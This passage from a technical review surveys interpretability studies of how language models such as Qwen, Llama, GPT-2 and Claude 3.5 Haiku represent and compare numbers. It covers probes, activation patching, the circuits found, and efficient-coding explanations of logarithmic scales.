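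Qwen was by far the most certain of its answers, yet it had the strongest statistical evidence of a ratio effect in accuracy. Such an effect therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is hesitating between two approximate values.

Mistral's results are hard to interpret because it failed on plain numerals when it had to answer A or B, but got 99.4 percent right in the patching experiment. The answer format doesn't fully explain the failure, because Mistral scored 75 percent on the harder expressions with the same labels. It also showed a ratio effect when the two quantities appeared in a short description, and it got 86 percent of those questions right. Its Weber fraction of 0.53 may therefore reflect one kind of question more than how Mistral represents quantities.

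Llama and Mistral scored between 47 and 50 percent on durations and distances, no better than guessing, despite the logarithmic arrangement. Cacioli takes this as evidence that a model can have an internal scale without being able to compare quantities. However, the questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models also had to convert them. The hidden states for equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different durations in the same unit. The registered plan called for a single-unit version in this situation, but Cacioli did not run it. It is therefore unclear whether the models failed to compare the quantities or to convert the units.

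Only the first of the three main hypotheses, a logarithmic arrangement, was supported. The second required both Llama and Mistral to follow Weber's law, and Mistral did not. The third concerned how finely the models distinguish small and large numbers, and the predicted pattern was missing for Mistral's numbers and for distances in both models. The third test is also hard to interpret because it used unevenly spaced numbers, with steps from 9 to 10 but also from 500 to 700.

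A version of Llama without instruction training had just as clear a logarithmic arrangement, but scored 50 percent on the expressions. Cacioli concludes that models acquire the scale in their initial training and learn to use it in instruction training. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less so, because a model that has never learned to follow instructions might fail to answer A or B for reasons unrelated to numbers.

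Cacioli then shifted the models' hidden states along the direction that best predicted a number's logarithm, and compared the effect with shifts along ten random directions. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic arrangement was fairly weak, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random shift. At layer 23, where the arrangement was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random shift. The change at layer 23 is listed as 1.1 points in the paper's text and 0.1 in a table, but only the larger figure fits the reported ratio. In Mistral, the effect was 1.1 points at layer 13 and 0.1 at layer 22.

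The early effect suggests that Llama uses information about size when it compares numbers, but the effect is small. The layers may differ because attention heads carry the numbers' sizes to the token where the model forms its answer. After that, changing the hidden states at the numbers should no longer matter, and a clear scale in a late layer could be left over from a comparison the model has already made.

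### When a probe does better than the model

Models also compare numbers less accurately when only one of them is in scientific notation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Fengting Yuchi, Li Du and Jason Eisner asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 50 to 70 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1-mini was right 92 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 94 percent of the time.

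For each open model, the researchers also trained a probe that uses the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. The probes were right 94 to 99 percent of the time. The table shows these results and the results of fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained the models further on the same 8,000 comparisons. For the results in the last column, they also trained each model to make the probe's prediction more accurate.

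| Model | Probe | Model's answer | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
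| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The title's claim that the models "know more than they can say" depends on whether the comparison between probe and model is fair. Each probe learned from 8,000 labelled examples, while the model saw one example in its prompt. That example misled some of the models. Llama-2-7B always chose the position that held the correct answer in the example, and it switched when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. Its score of 51 percent is therefore evidence of copying rather than ignorance about numbers. All the models improved when given more examples, up to five.

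Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 comparisons makes the test fairer and reduces the average gap between probe and model from 39 points to 5. Llama-3.1 did slightly better than its probe. Most of the original gap therefore seems to reflect how little the models had been shown about the task, although fine-tuning also changed them internally, so they were no longer the same models that the probes had tested.

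A successful probe might also do the comparison itself. If a hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers, the probe can subtract one from the other with a weighted sum, even if the model never does. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this from the four models in which the probe for the larger number did especially well. On close pairs, that probe was also far better than one trained to estimate the ratio of the two numbers. Training may explain part of the advantage, because a probe that only has to choose the larger number is fitted mainly to close pairs, while one that estimates ratios must fit the whole range. That alone would not explain why three models lacked the advantage.

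A probe trained on Mistral's hidden states estimated the sizes of numbers almost perfectly when its training included both ordinary decimals and scientific notation. A probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, explaining 56 percent of the variation in one direction and 34 percent in the reverse direction. The hidden states therefore encode each number's size, but not clearly in one form that works for both notations, as a single mental number line would require. On numbers in scientific papers, the typical error rose from 2.3 percent to 19 percent.

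None of this shows that the models use the information when they answer, as Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge. But they found that models whose first three layers supported better probes tended to give better answers, and they treat the fine-tuning results as a test of whether this relationship is causal. Adding the probe to fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 3.2 points, though Llama-3.1 did slightly worse.

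The gain is weak evidence that a better internal scale improves the answers. The added probe was learning which number is larger, the same question the models were already learning to answer, so they may have benefited from more training on it. When the researchers instead trained the models to represent each number's size more accurately, the models' answers did not improve. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that these representations were already accurate enough.

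The errors resemble a human ratio effect. When the two numbers differed by less than about 7 percent, the small models were near chance even with five examples, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were right 75 to 85 percent of the time. But both GPT models made some errors on pairs that were far apart. The open models' answers generally became less accurate as numbers grew longer, but the probes did not, so a number's written length seems to cause difficulty separately from its size.

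### Comparing centimetres with metres

Sasaki and colleagues found a similar decline near equality in quantities with units, and then tested what caused it. They asked five base models and two instruction-trained ones which of two lengths or masses was larger. The correct answer depends on what they call the quantity margin, the difference between the logarithms (to base 10) of the two quantities in a common unit. For two numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ whose units have sizes *s*₁ and *s*₂, it is

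(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

The first quantity is larger if the difference between the logarithms of the numbers plus the difference between the logarithms of the units is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithms of the numbers differ by 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96. Those of the units differ by −2, because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. These two large differences have opposite signs and almost cancel, leaving −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger by about 9 percent.

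All seven models were less accurate when the two quantities were nearly equal. This held for lengths and masses, and for metric and imperial units. Accuracy was generally lower when a question mixed the two systems. The table gives accuracy on one version of the task, averaged over cases where the first quantity was larger and cases where the second was.

| Larger quantity divided by smaller | Model writes out the quantity | Model answers A or B |
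|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.6 | 77% | 81% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 88% | 92% |
| 3.2 to 10 | 93% | 98% |
| 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

At least some small models can compare quantities in different units well above chance, even when the quantities are close. These scores make Cacioli's chance-level results for durations and distances look less like a general inability.

As with Cacioli's Llama, no single Weber fraction fits the table, even though it looks at first like the human ratio effect. Calculated from the middle of each range, the Weber fraction for the first column is roughly 0.2 for the closest pairs, 0.5 for the next group and 0.85 for pairs that differ by a factor of 3.2 to 10. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would make almost no errors in that last group, but the model was wrong 7 percent of the time.

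Sasaki and colleagues propose instead that the models weigh separate cues, such as which number is larger and which unit is larger, without first converting both quantities to a common unit. When the quantities are far apart, the cues usually agree or one clearly outweighs the other. When the quantities are nearly equal but have different units, the two cues must conflict.

Researchers measured how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one quantity over the other and tried to predict that preference from different sets of cues. For metric lengths that differed by less than a factor of 1.6, two cues (which number was larger and which unit was larger) explained 76 percent of the variation in preference, while the true margin between the lengths explained 2 percent. Across all pairs, the two cues explained 82 percent and the margin 69 percent.

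The figure of 2 percent could be misleading because the researchers fitted a straight line to pairs with a wide range of margins. Such a line predicts hardly any preference when the margin is small, but a model might switch sharply from one answer to the other at equality. The researchers repeated the analysis with curves that allow a sharp switch. The true margin then became the best predictor over all pairs, but it remained a poor one near equality, where the number and unit cues did much better. The evidence for separate cues is therefore strong for close pairs and weaker for the rest.

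These two cues alone cannot produce accurate answers near equality. When 110 cm or 130 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the first number is larger and the second unit is larger, so a model that used only these cues would choose the same side both times and be wrong once. Qwen3-4B-Base was right about 77 percent of the time near equality. Pairs with the same unit may account for some of this accuracy, since the number cue is always right for them, but the model probably also has some finer information about size. In a preliminary test, the researchers could read the true margin from the model's hidden states, and more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.

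They also intervened on the hidden states. They used distributed alignment search to look for separate parts of a hidden state that correspond to chosen variables, here the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. They replaced each part with the matching part from another question, then checked whether the model gave the answer that the new values implied. Guessing would have matched that answer half the time.

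At the end of the second quantity, the model gave the implied answer in 88 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the layer. A further test used the same pairs of questions and intended answers for every set of variables. The figure was 89 percent in this test, compared with 81 percent when the variables were the two quantities in a common unit and 78 percent when they were the four original numbers and unit sizes. The results were close to chance when the researchers swapped the two parts or chose them at random.

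The interventions support the explanation's claim about the order in which the model combines its information, but not its claim that the model uses crude cues. A model could compare number with number and unit with unit without using a shortcut, because adding the two exact differences gives the quantity margin, which is always right. The evidence for crude cues comes from the model's preferences near equality. The result of 81 percent for quantities in a common unit also suggests that the model has some information in that form. Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact calculation and shortcuts may exist in the same model.

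This is still the clearest case in which a model's accuracy resembles the human curve but appears to have another cause. A noisy scale would make 110 cm and 1.2 m hard to compare because the lengths are close, while the cue account attributes the difficulty to a conflict, since 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre. People have a comparable problem with 47 and 62, where the smaller number has the larger ones digit, so difficulty with conflicting parts does not by itself distinguish models from people. A better test is to compare 110 cm with 120 cm, which are the same two lengths in a single unit. A noisy scale predicts that this pair will be just as hard, whereas the cue account predicts that it will be easier.

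## How models compute a comparison

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's answers alone how it reached them, as the unit cues in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* show. They have therefore looked for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task, and changed the information inside them to see whether the answer changes.

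### GPT-2 and the length of a war

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers, compares years. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2's tokenizer splits most years into two tokens, here 17 and 32, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, GPT-2 gave valid end years an average of 82 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. The cutoff was sharp, whereas with an imprecise number line, 1731 would get nearly as much probability as 1733.

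To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave one component at a time the input it would have received if the war had started in 1701. A component that normally favours years after 32 would then favour years after 01, including years such as 1710, which are impossible for a war that started in 1732. Seven attention heads and the last four MLPs had the largest effects. At the end of the sentence, the heads attend to the 32 and copy it to that position. The MLPs then raise the probability of years above 32, although the earliest of the four works mainly by passing information to the other three.

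In the MLP that Hanna and colleagues examined most closely, each of the 3,072 neurons raises the scores of a fixed set of end years and lowers the scores of another set, by an amount that depends on the start year. Adding up the effects of the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of "greater than 32", a comparison that no single neuron performed.

The researchers then tested the circuit as a whole. When only the circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received 01, GPT-2 kept about 90 percent of its performance. When only the circuit received 01, GPT-2 favoured invalid years by 37 points. The circuit was therefore necessary for the task and mostly sufficient for it.

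Hanna and colleagues had less success in showing that GPT-2 uses an ordered scale, and write that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally". The start years lay in numerical order in the input to the MLPs, but removing the dimensions that held this order hardly affected the answers. Even when they removed all the information about the year that a weighted sum could read from the heads' output, the 82-point advantage fell only to 65 points. *Beyond Components* (2025) found that one of the seven heads locates the years using several directions with overlapping information. Such redundancy could hide the effect of removing a few dimensions.

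The circuit might also be a lookup table, in which the heads supply the 32 and the MLPs retrieve a memorised list of later years. Moyer and Landauer considered a similar explanation for people. GPT-2 also used the same circuit when the prompt called for an earlier year. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it again favoured years after 32. A person who has placed two years on a scale can use the same positions to say which came earlier or which came later.

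The GPT-2 circuit has since become a reference case, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses it to test AI agents that try to explain what a model's components do.

### Changing a remembered birth year

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found better evidence that models use an ordered direction. They asked Llama 3 8B questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, which require the model to recall both birth years. They used partial least squares to find the direction in the hidden states that best predicted people's birth years, then shifted the hidden state at the second name along it and counted how many yes-or-no answers changed.

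The push changed more answers than a push in a random direction did, for both birth and death years. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for birth years. The push had this effect only in roughly the first half of the layers, perhaps because the models had already used the information before the later layers. For the latitudes of places, the push had little more effect than a random one, but Llama answered only 56 percent of the latitude questions correctly without the push.

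These results show that the direction affects the answers, but not that it works like a number line. If it did, moving Messi's birth to a later year could change "no" to "yes" but never the reverse. El-Shangiti and colleagues counted both kinds of change as successes, so a push that changed answers merely by disrupting the model would also have counted. The random pushes control for general disruption, but not for disruption specific to this direction. The evidence from Qwen is especially weak because the model answered at most 58 percent of the birth-year comparisons correctly with any of the ten prompts.

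### Two numbers in Qwen

Hindupur and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a language model compares two written numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly compared all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. According to their analysis, the model compares 99 with 61 in five steps.

1. By layer 13, the hidden state at the last digit of 99 has a position along one direction that rises with the size of the number. The state at the last digit of 61 has a similar position for 61, along a direction of its own.
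2. In layer 14, attention head 14 looks back from 61 to 99 and copies the position of 99 into the hidden state at 61. It looks back in this way whatever the first number is.
3. The copied position lies along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for 61, and the two add up. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are these directions, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ convert the numbers into positions, the sum is *f*₁(99)·*v*₁ + *f*₂(61)·*v*₂. This is a point on a plane, with one coordinate for each number.
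4. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare the two coordinates within limited ranges. Some respond when the second number is larger, but only in one part of the plane. Others detect which part of the plane the pair is in.
5. Neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these local results. Each responds positively when the second number is larger and negatively when the first is larger, over the whole range of numbers. Together they write the result along a single direction in the hidden state.

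A single weighted sum could make the comparison more simply, because a straight line across the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. The local comparisons probably come from the way Qwen's neurons work. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate that closes when its value is low. A neuron can therefore respond to the difference between the two coordinates in one region and have almost no output elsewhere.

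Hindupur and colleagues found that twelve of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs, six in each, perform much of this computation. When the researchers held these twelve at their original values, changing a pair's position on the plane affected the answer significantly less.

The direction in layer 15 records which number is larger, but not its value. Qwen still has to retrieve that number's digits from the prompt, and how it does so is not yet known.

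### Testing each step

To test these steps, the researchers ran Qwen on 12 and 61, which it normally answers with 61. During the run, they replaced parts of its internal state with those from the run on 99 and 61. Replacing only the position along the first number's direction made Qwen answer 12, the first number in its current prompt. Replacing the copied position in head 14's output, the point on the plane, or the answer direction in layer 15 also produced 12.

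The table gives the share of 400 test cases in which a patch changed the answer in this way. The middle column covers pairs of prompts that differ in the first number, as in this example, and the last column covers pairs that differ in the second.

| Part of the state replaced | First number differed | Second number differed |
|---|---|---|
| First number, layer 13: one direction | 94.0% | not tested |
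| First number, layer 13: whole state | 7.2% | not tested |
| Second number, layer 13: one direction | 0% | 79.0% |
| Second number, layer 13: whole state | 0% | 98.0% |
| Head 14's output: direction for the first number | 46.0% | 0% |
| Second number, layer 14: plane with both numbers | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Second number, layer 14: whole state | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Second number, layer 15: answer direction | 100% | 65.5% |

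The evidence is strongest for the plane, because patching only two dimensions of the 3,584-dimensional state worked nearly as well as patching all of it. The results also support the claim that information about the first number reaches the second number's position in layer 14, because patches there in earlier layers could not make up for a change in the first number.

The result at the first number is harder to explain. Replacing the whole state also replaces its position along the chosen direction, yet the whole-state patch worked in only 7 percent of cases, while patching the single direction worked in 94 percent. Something else in the state must counteract the change. Patching one direction also creates a state that no real number produces, with the position of 99 along that direction and everything else from 12.

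The researchers found the direction at the first number by training it to change the answer. This method can exploit such unnatural states, and it can also overfit. With 16 training examples, one direction succeeded in every training case but in only 69 percent of new ones, so the researchers used 128 examples.

The answer direction is less general than the five steps suggest. The researchers trained this direction on cases in which the first number differed. It worked in all the test cases of that kind but in only about two thirds of those in which the second number differed, so Qwen may record the result in more than one way.

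### Resemblance to a number line

This is broadly similar to the human account, in that each number gets a position that depends on its size, and the answer depends on which position is further along. Qwen's numbers also form curved patterns such as the helix, but this comparison seems to need only the straight directions. Hindupur and colleagues describe the positions with a logarithmic curve but do not test whether it fits better than even spacing.

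The local comparisons have no counterpart in the human account, in which a single comparison works the same way over the whole scale. Monkeys have neurons that respond to a limited range of numbers, but each one responds most strongly to a single number. Some of Qwen's neurons instead respond only to certain combinations of two numbers.

The experiments provide very little evidence about the distance effect, because the numbers in each tested pair differed by at least 10 and had different first digits. The tests therefore included no pairs such as 54 and 55, or 49 and 51. A method that compared only the tens digits would have given the right answer for every tested pair.

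Qwen compares 54 with 55 correctly, but the positions on the plane may be too imprecise to tell them apart. The value of the first number explains 87 percent of the variation in its copied position. If the spacing is roughly even, the remaining 13 percent corresponds to a typical error of about 10 in the number. Some of this error may depend on the second number in a way that later neurons can correct. Otherwise, Qwen must use additional information for close pairs, such as the separate digits.

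A direct test would be to repeat the patches on pairs with the same first digit, and on pairs that people find unequally difficult to compare, such as 42 and 57 versus 47 and 62. If the plane still controlled the answer for 54 and 55, the evidence for a number line would be much stronger. If the patches failed there, Qwen would be using one method for distant numbers and another for close ones.

### Sufficient and necessary components

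*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of patching. Researchers can copy a component's state from a run with the original prompt into a run with an altered prompt, to see what is sufficient to restore the original behaviour, or copy from the altered run into the original one, to see what breaks it. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for these experiments, treats the first as a test of sufficiency and the second as a test of necessity.

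Restoring a component and disabling it can give different results. If two heads both copy the first number, for example, restoring either might be enough to restore the answer, but disabling either might change nothing because the other still works. If the answer depends on two components together, restoring only one may leave it unchanged. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, interprets it that way.

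Hanna and colleagues tested whether GPT-2's circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the comparison. Hindupur and colleagues mostly tested sufficiency, and they say that Qwen might still answer correctly without the components they found. There are signs of another route. A direction they trained at the second number in layer 13 partly reflected which number was larger, even though head 14 had not yet copied the first number. That early information was too weak to control the answer, but Qwen might rely on it more if the later components failed.

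Removing a component by setting its output to zero can also put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. *reward-lens* warns that any patch can do this, though zeros are especially likely to. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem, and notes that researchers can patch anything from a whole layer to a direction that runs across many neurons. This choice can affect the result, because a single direction can have more influence than the state it belongs to, as in Qwen. It can also lack information that the model holds in other directions, as may have happened in Cacioli's test of Llama.

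### Three numbers

When given three numbers, Qwen seems to check whether each one is the largest so far. For 40, 90 and 60, it compares 90 with 40 and records "yes" at 90. At 60, two attention heads bring in the earlier numbers, and the hidden state becomes a sum of three positions along three directions. Neurons in layer 14 again make local comparisons, and a direction in layer 15 records that 60 is not the largest.

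At the end of the prompt, an attention head in layer 20 attends to the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model searches backwards for the most recent "yes", which is at 90. This rule always works because any larger number that came later would have its own "yes".

A person reading a list might also keep track of the largest number so far. But the person would need to compare 60 only with 90, whereas Qwen uses both 40 and 90 in the comparison. When the result at 60 is "no", Qwen's state at that point also does not record which earlier number is the largest.

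The evidence for this method is weaker than the evidence for how models compare two numbers. Many of the patches hardly ever changed the model's answer, so the researchers measured how far each patch shifted its preference between candidate answers. The explanation of how the model turns the "yes" and "no" records into a final choice is still a hypothesis.

### Comparing the length of a line with its limit

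Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of comparison in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. They looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or source code. To place a line break correctly, the model has to compare the number of characters already on the line with the maximum width, then decide whether the next word will fit. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line so far has 42. The next word, "aluminum", does not fit, so the model should start a new line. In a matching example, the next word is "tin", which fits.

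Neither the count nor the width appears in the text as a number, and the model receives tokens rather than characters. In this respect the task is more like judging an array of dots than comparing written digits.

Gurnee and colleagues first used a dictionary of ten million features, which are patterns of activity that a separate program learns to pick out from a model's hidden states. Ten of them followed the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Features for larger counts covered wider ranges, like the neurons that Nieder and Miller recorded in monkeys. These features resemble number-tuned cells more closely than anything in Qwen's comparison does. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found position features in open models whose activity also rises to a peak and falls again.

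The ten features trace a curve in the hidden states. When the researchers averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation, and the counts followed a twisting path through them. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), so a good linear fit does not by itself show that the scale is straight.

The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without the enormous values that a straight line with 150 well-separated points would need for the largest counts. It also allows an attention head to detect when two quantities are close. An attention head computes its attention scores by multiplying vectors together. If the count and the width lay on straight lines, their product would grow as either of them grew, so it would not indicate when the two were nearly equal.

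When counts and widths are represented as curves, an attention head can rotate one curve relative to the other until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In the ordinary hidden state, the cosine between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25. After the head's transformation, the cosine between a count and the slightly larger width is close to 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

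One such head is not precise enough, because its output is almost the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model has several of these heads, each with a different offset, and their combined output separates all the distances in the relevant range. Gurnee and colleagues compare the resulting features to boundary cells, neurons in mammals that fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

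The last step is similar to Qwen's method. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary separated line breaks from other tokens fairly well (AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The two models may use curves differently because their tasks differ. To find the larger of two numbers, Qwen only has to compute which position is further along. Claude also has to estimate how much room remains, and the rotated curves provide that estimate.

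Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold the character count, Claude became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens, which is evidence that it needs the count to predict line breaks. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with the average state for other counts, and this was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Both tests also worked for the number of characters remaining.

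The researchers then looked for text that would disrupt the mechanism. In records of changes to source code, the characters "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to start counting. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, Claude no longer predicted the line break. They also tried 180 other pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, but a few strongly disrupted the prediction, and most of these were also common in code.

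The "@@" string also misled Claude when it had to say which of two pieces of text was shorter. Gurnee and colleagues compare such cases to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks, but they do not claim the causes are the same. Nothing in the account of how humans compare numbers corresponds to the rotated curves or the restarted count. The features that widen with the count fit that account, but they represent one quantity and do not make the comparison.

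### Whether other models use the same circuit

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". All six were at least 98 percent accurate. They swapped the numbers to reverse the correct answer, then patched one attention head at a time at the end of the prompt. The table shows the effects of the two strongest heads in each model. An effect of 1 would mean that the patch fully restored the model's original preference between "Yes" and "No".

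| Model | Accuracy | Strongest head | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The four Qwen models had similar circuits. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 had the largest effects, and both received input from one head in layer 20. One mainly fed a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other fed one that promotes "No". Adding or subtracting each head's main direction steadily shifted the model's preference and often reversed its answer.

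Bhardia and colleagues plotted each layer's hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation to find where the answer first appears. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" cases separated only after the layer that contained the strongest head. In Llama, they had separated by layer 13, two layers before its strongest head, and in Gemma they began to separate at layer 18, seven layers before its strongest head. The researchers conclude that the Qwen heads create the signal, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many components.

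The contrast is less clear than this conclusion suggests. The gap between the strongest head and the next is larger in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B, so only Gemma looks clearly spread out by this measure. Looking at only two directions of a hidden state can also miss information in the others.

The Qwen heads may not perform the comparison either. Hindupur and colleagues found that the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B had computed a result by layer 15, at the second number. The head that Bhardia and colleagues identified in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 18 and acts at the end of the prompt, so it may only carry forward a result already computed. The two studies used different questions, but running both analyses on the same prompts would settle this.

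In all six models, patching the first digit or token of each number affected the answer. Bhardia and colleagues found the same in Qwen2.5-3B for numbers with two, four and eight digits. This resembles the way people compare long numbers. But two random four-digit numbers start with different digits about 89 percent of the time, so the first digit usually decides the answer under any correct method. Pairs such as 1923 and 1987 would be more informative because they would show whether the third digit becomes the important one when the first two match.

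Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found larger differences between models on GPT-2's war task. Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B all produced a valid end year 99.6 percent of the time. In each model, Xu selected the five heads with the strongest attention from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the start year, and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 69 points in Pythia, 5 points in OLMoE and less than 1 point in OLMo. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

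Replacing the heads in OLMo reduced the model's preference for valid years over invalid ones from 5.0 to about 3.0 in raw score, which was still enough for the right answer. In OLMoE, another group of eight heads, which attend to the preceding token, mattered slightly more than the five that Xu had selected. Xu did not test the MLPs, where GPT-2 makes the comparison, so the three models might still compare the start year with possible end years in the same way, even if they deliver the start year differently.

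## Why a compressed number scale appears in brains and in networks

Language models differ in the components they use to compare numbers, but many place numbers on a compressed scale, as people and monkeys seem to. Brains and language models have little in common physically, so the compression may come from something they both encounter. The main candidate explanation is that small numbers are much more common than large ones.

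### A scale that follows experience

Efficient coding explains compression as a way of dividing up limited resolution. Suppose a system gives each range of numbers a share of its internal scale equal to that range's share of its experience. The position of a number *n* is then the share of experience that lies below it. If frequency falls as 1/*n*, adding up the frequencies from 1 to *n* gives approximately ln *n*. Dividing by the total for a range that ends at *N* gives

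position of *n* = ln *n* / ln *N*

With *N* = 1,000, the number 10 is a third of the way along the scale and 100 is two thirds of the way. Each factor of ten therefore takes up a third of the scale, which is logarithmic compression.

In *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016), the neuroscientists Deep Ganguli and Eero Simoncelli derived this rule for a fixed number of neurons with a fixed total firing rate, each of which responds to a limited range of values. The group transmits the most information when the density of neurons at each value is proportional to how often that value occurs. The range each neuron responds to, and the smallest difference the group can detect, should then be inversely proportional to that frequency. If frequency falls as 1/*n*, both grow in proportion to *n*. This gives Weber's law, and it fits the broader responses of monkey neurons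 that prefer larger numbers.

Ganguli and Simoncelli tested the theory on five properties of sounds and images, such as pitch and edge orientation, but not on number. For the four properties with suitable neural recordings, the theory explained 40 to 69 percent of the variation in the ranges to which neurons responded.

The form of the scale also depends on what the system is optimised for. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012) show in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* that if the goal is to minimise errors in telling values apart, rather than to transmit the most information, the density of neurons should be proportional to the square root of frequency. A frequency of 1/*n* would then produce a square-root scale, with 71 percent of the space going to numbers from 100 to 1,000.

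Steven Piantadosi applied this kind of reasoning to number in 2016. He also minimised error and arrived at a logarithmic scale, but he started from the estimate that people's need for a number falls as 1/*n*², whose square root is 1/*n*. The two versions agree on the logarithm only because they assume different frequencies. If frequency fell as 1/*n*² and the goal were to transmit information, the numbers from 1 to 10 would take up 90 percent of the scale.

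### Six million numbers from the web

To see whether text meets the theory's assumption, Cacioli counted 6,046,515 mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell roughly as *n* to the power −0.77, more slowly than 1/*n*. With this exponent, the same derivation gives

position of *n* = (*n*^0.23 − 1) / (1,000^0.23 − 1)

The table shows the share of the scale that each factor of ten would receive. These shares come from applying the derivation above to Cacioli's exponent, and Cacioli does not report them. The last row uses the compression that Cacioli measured in hidden states.

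| Basis of the scale | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Web frequencies, minimising error | 5% | 19% | 77% |
| Web frequencies, maximising information | 18% | 30% | 51% |
| Frequency of 1/*n*, maximising information | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Scale fitted to models' hidden states | 33% | 33% | 34% |

The calculation treats numbers as continuous. Summing over whole numbers instead only slightly changes the shares calculated from web frequencies for maximising information, which become 20, 30 and 50 percent.

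The web count thus predicts a compressed scale, but one less compressed than Cacioli found in the models. Cacioli considers the exponent close enough to 1 because any value from 0.5 to 1.5 produces approximately logarithmic compression. That range is too wide. A logarithmic scale would give the three factors of ten equal shares, but an exponent of 0.5 would give them 7, 22 and 71 percent of the scale, and an exponent of 1.5 would reverse those shares.

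A different measurement also suggests that models compress numbers more than the web count predicts. If the web exponent applied, the gaps between AlQuabeh and colleagues' clusters of numbers would grow by a factor of 1.7 from one power of ten to the next. But in the five models with well-ordered numbers, the factor was between 0.54 and 1.33.

### Why models might compress more than the count predicts

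Part of the gap may come from how researchers measured the compression. Cacioli's fitting procedure may have stopped at the lowest value it allowed. In both studies, hidden states jump where numbers gain a digit, which could also make a mildly compressed scale look closer to logarithmic.

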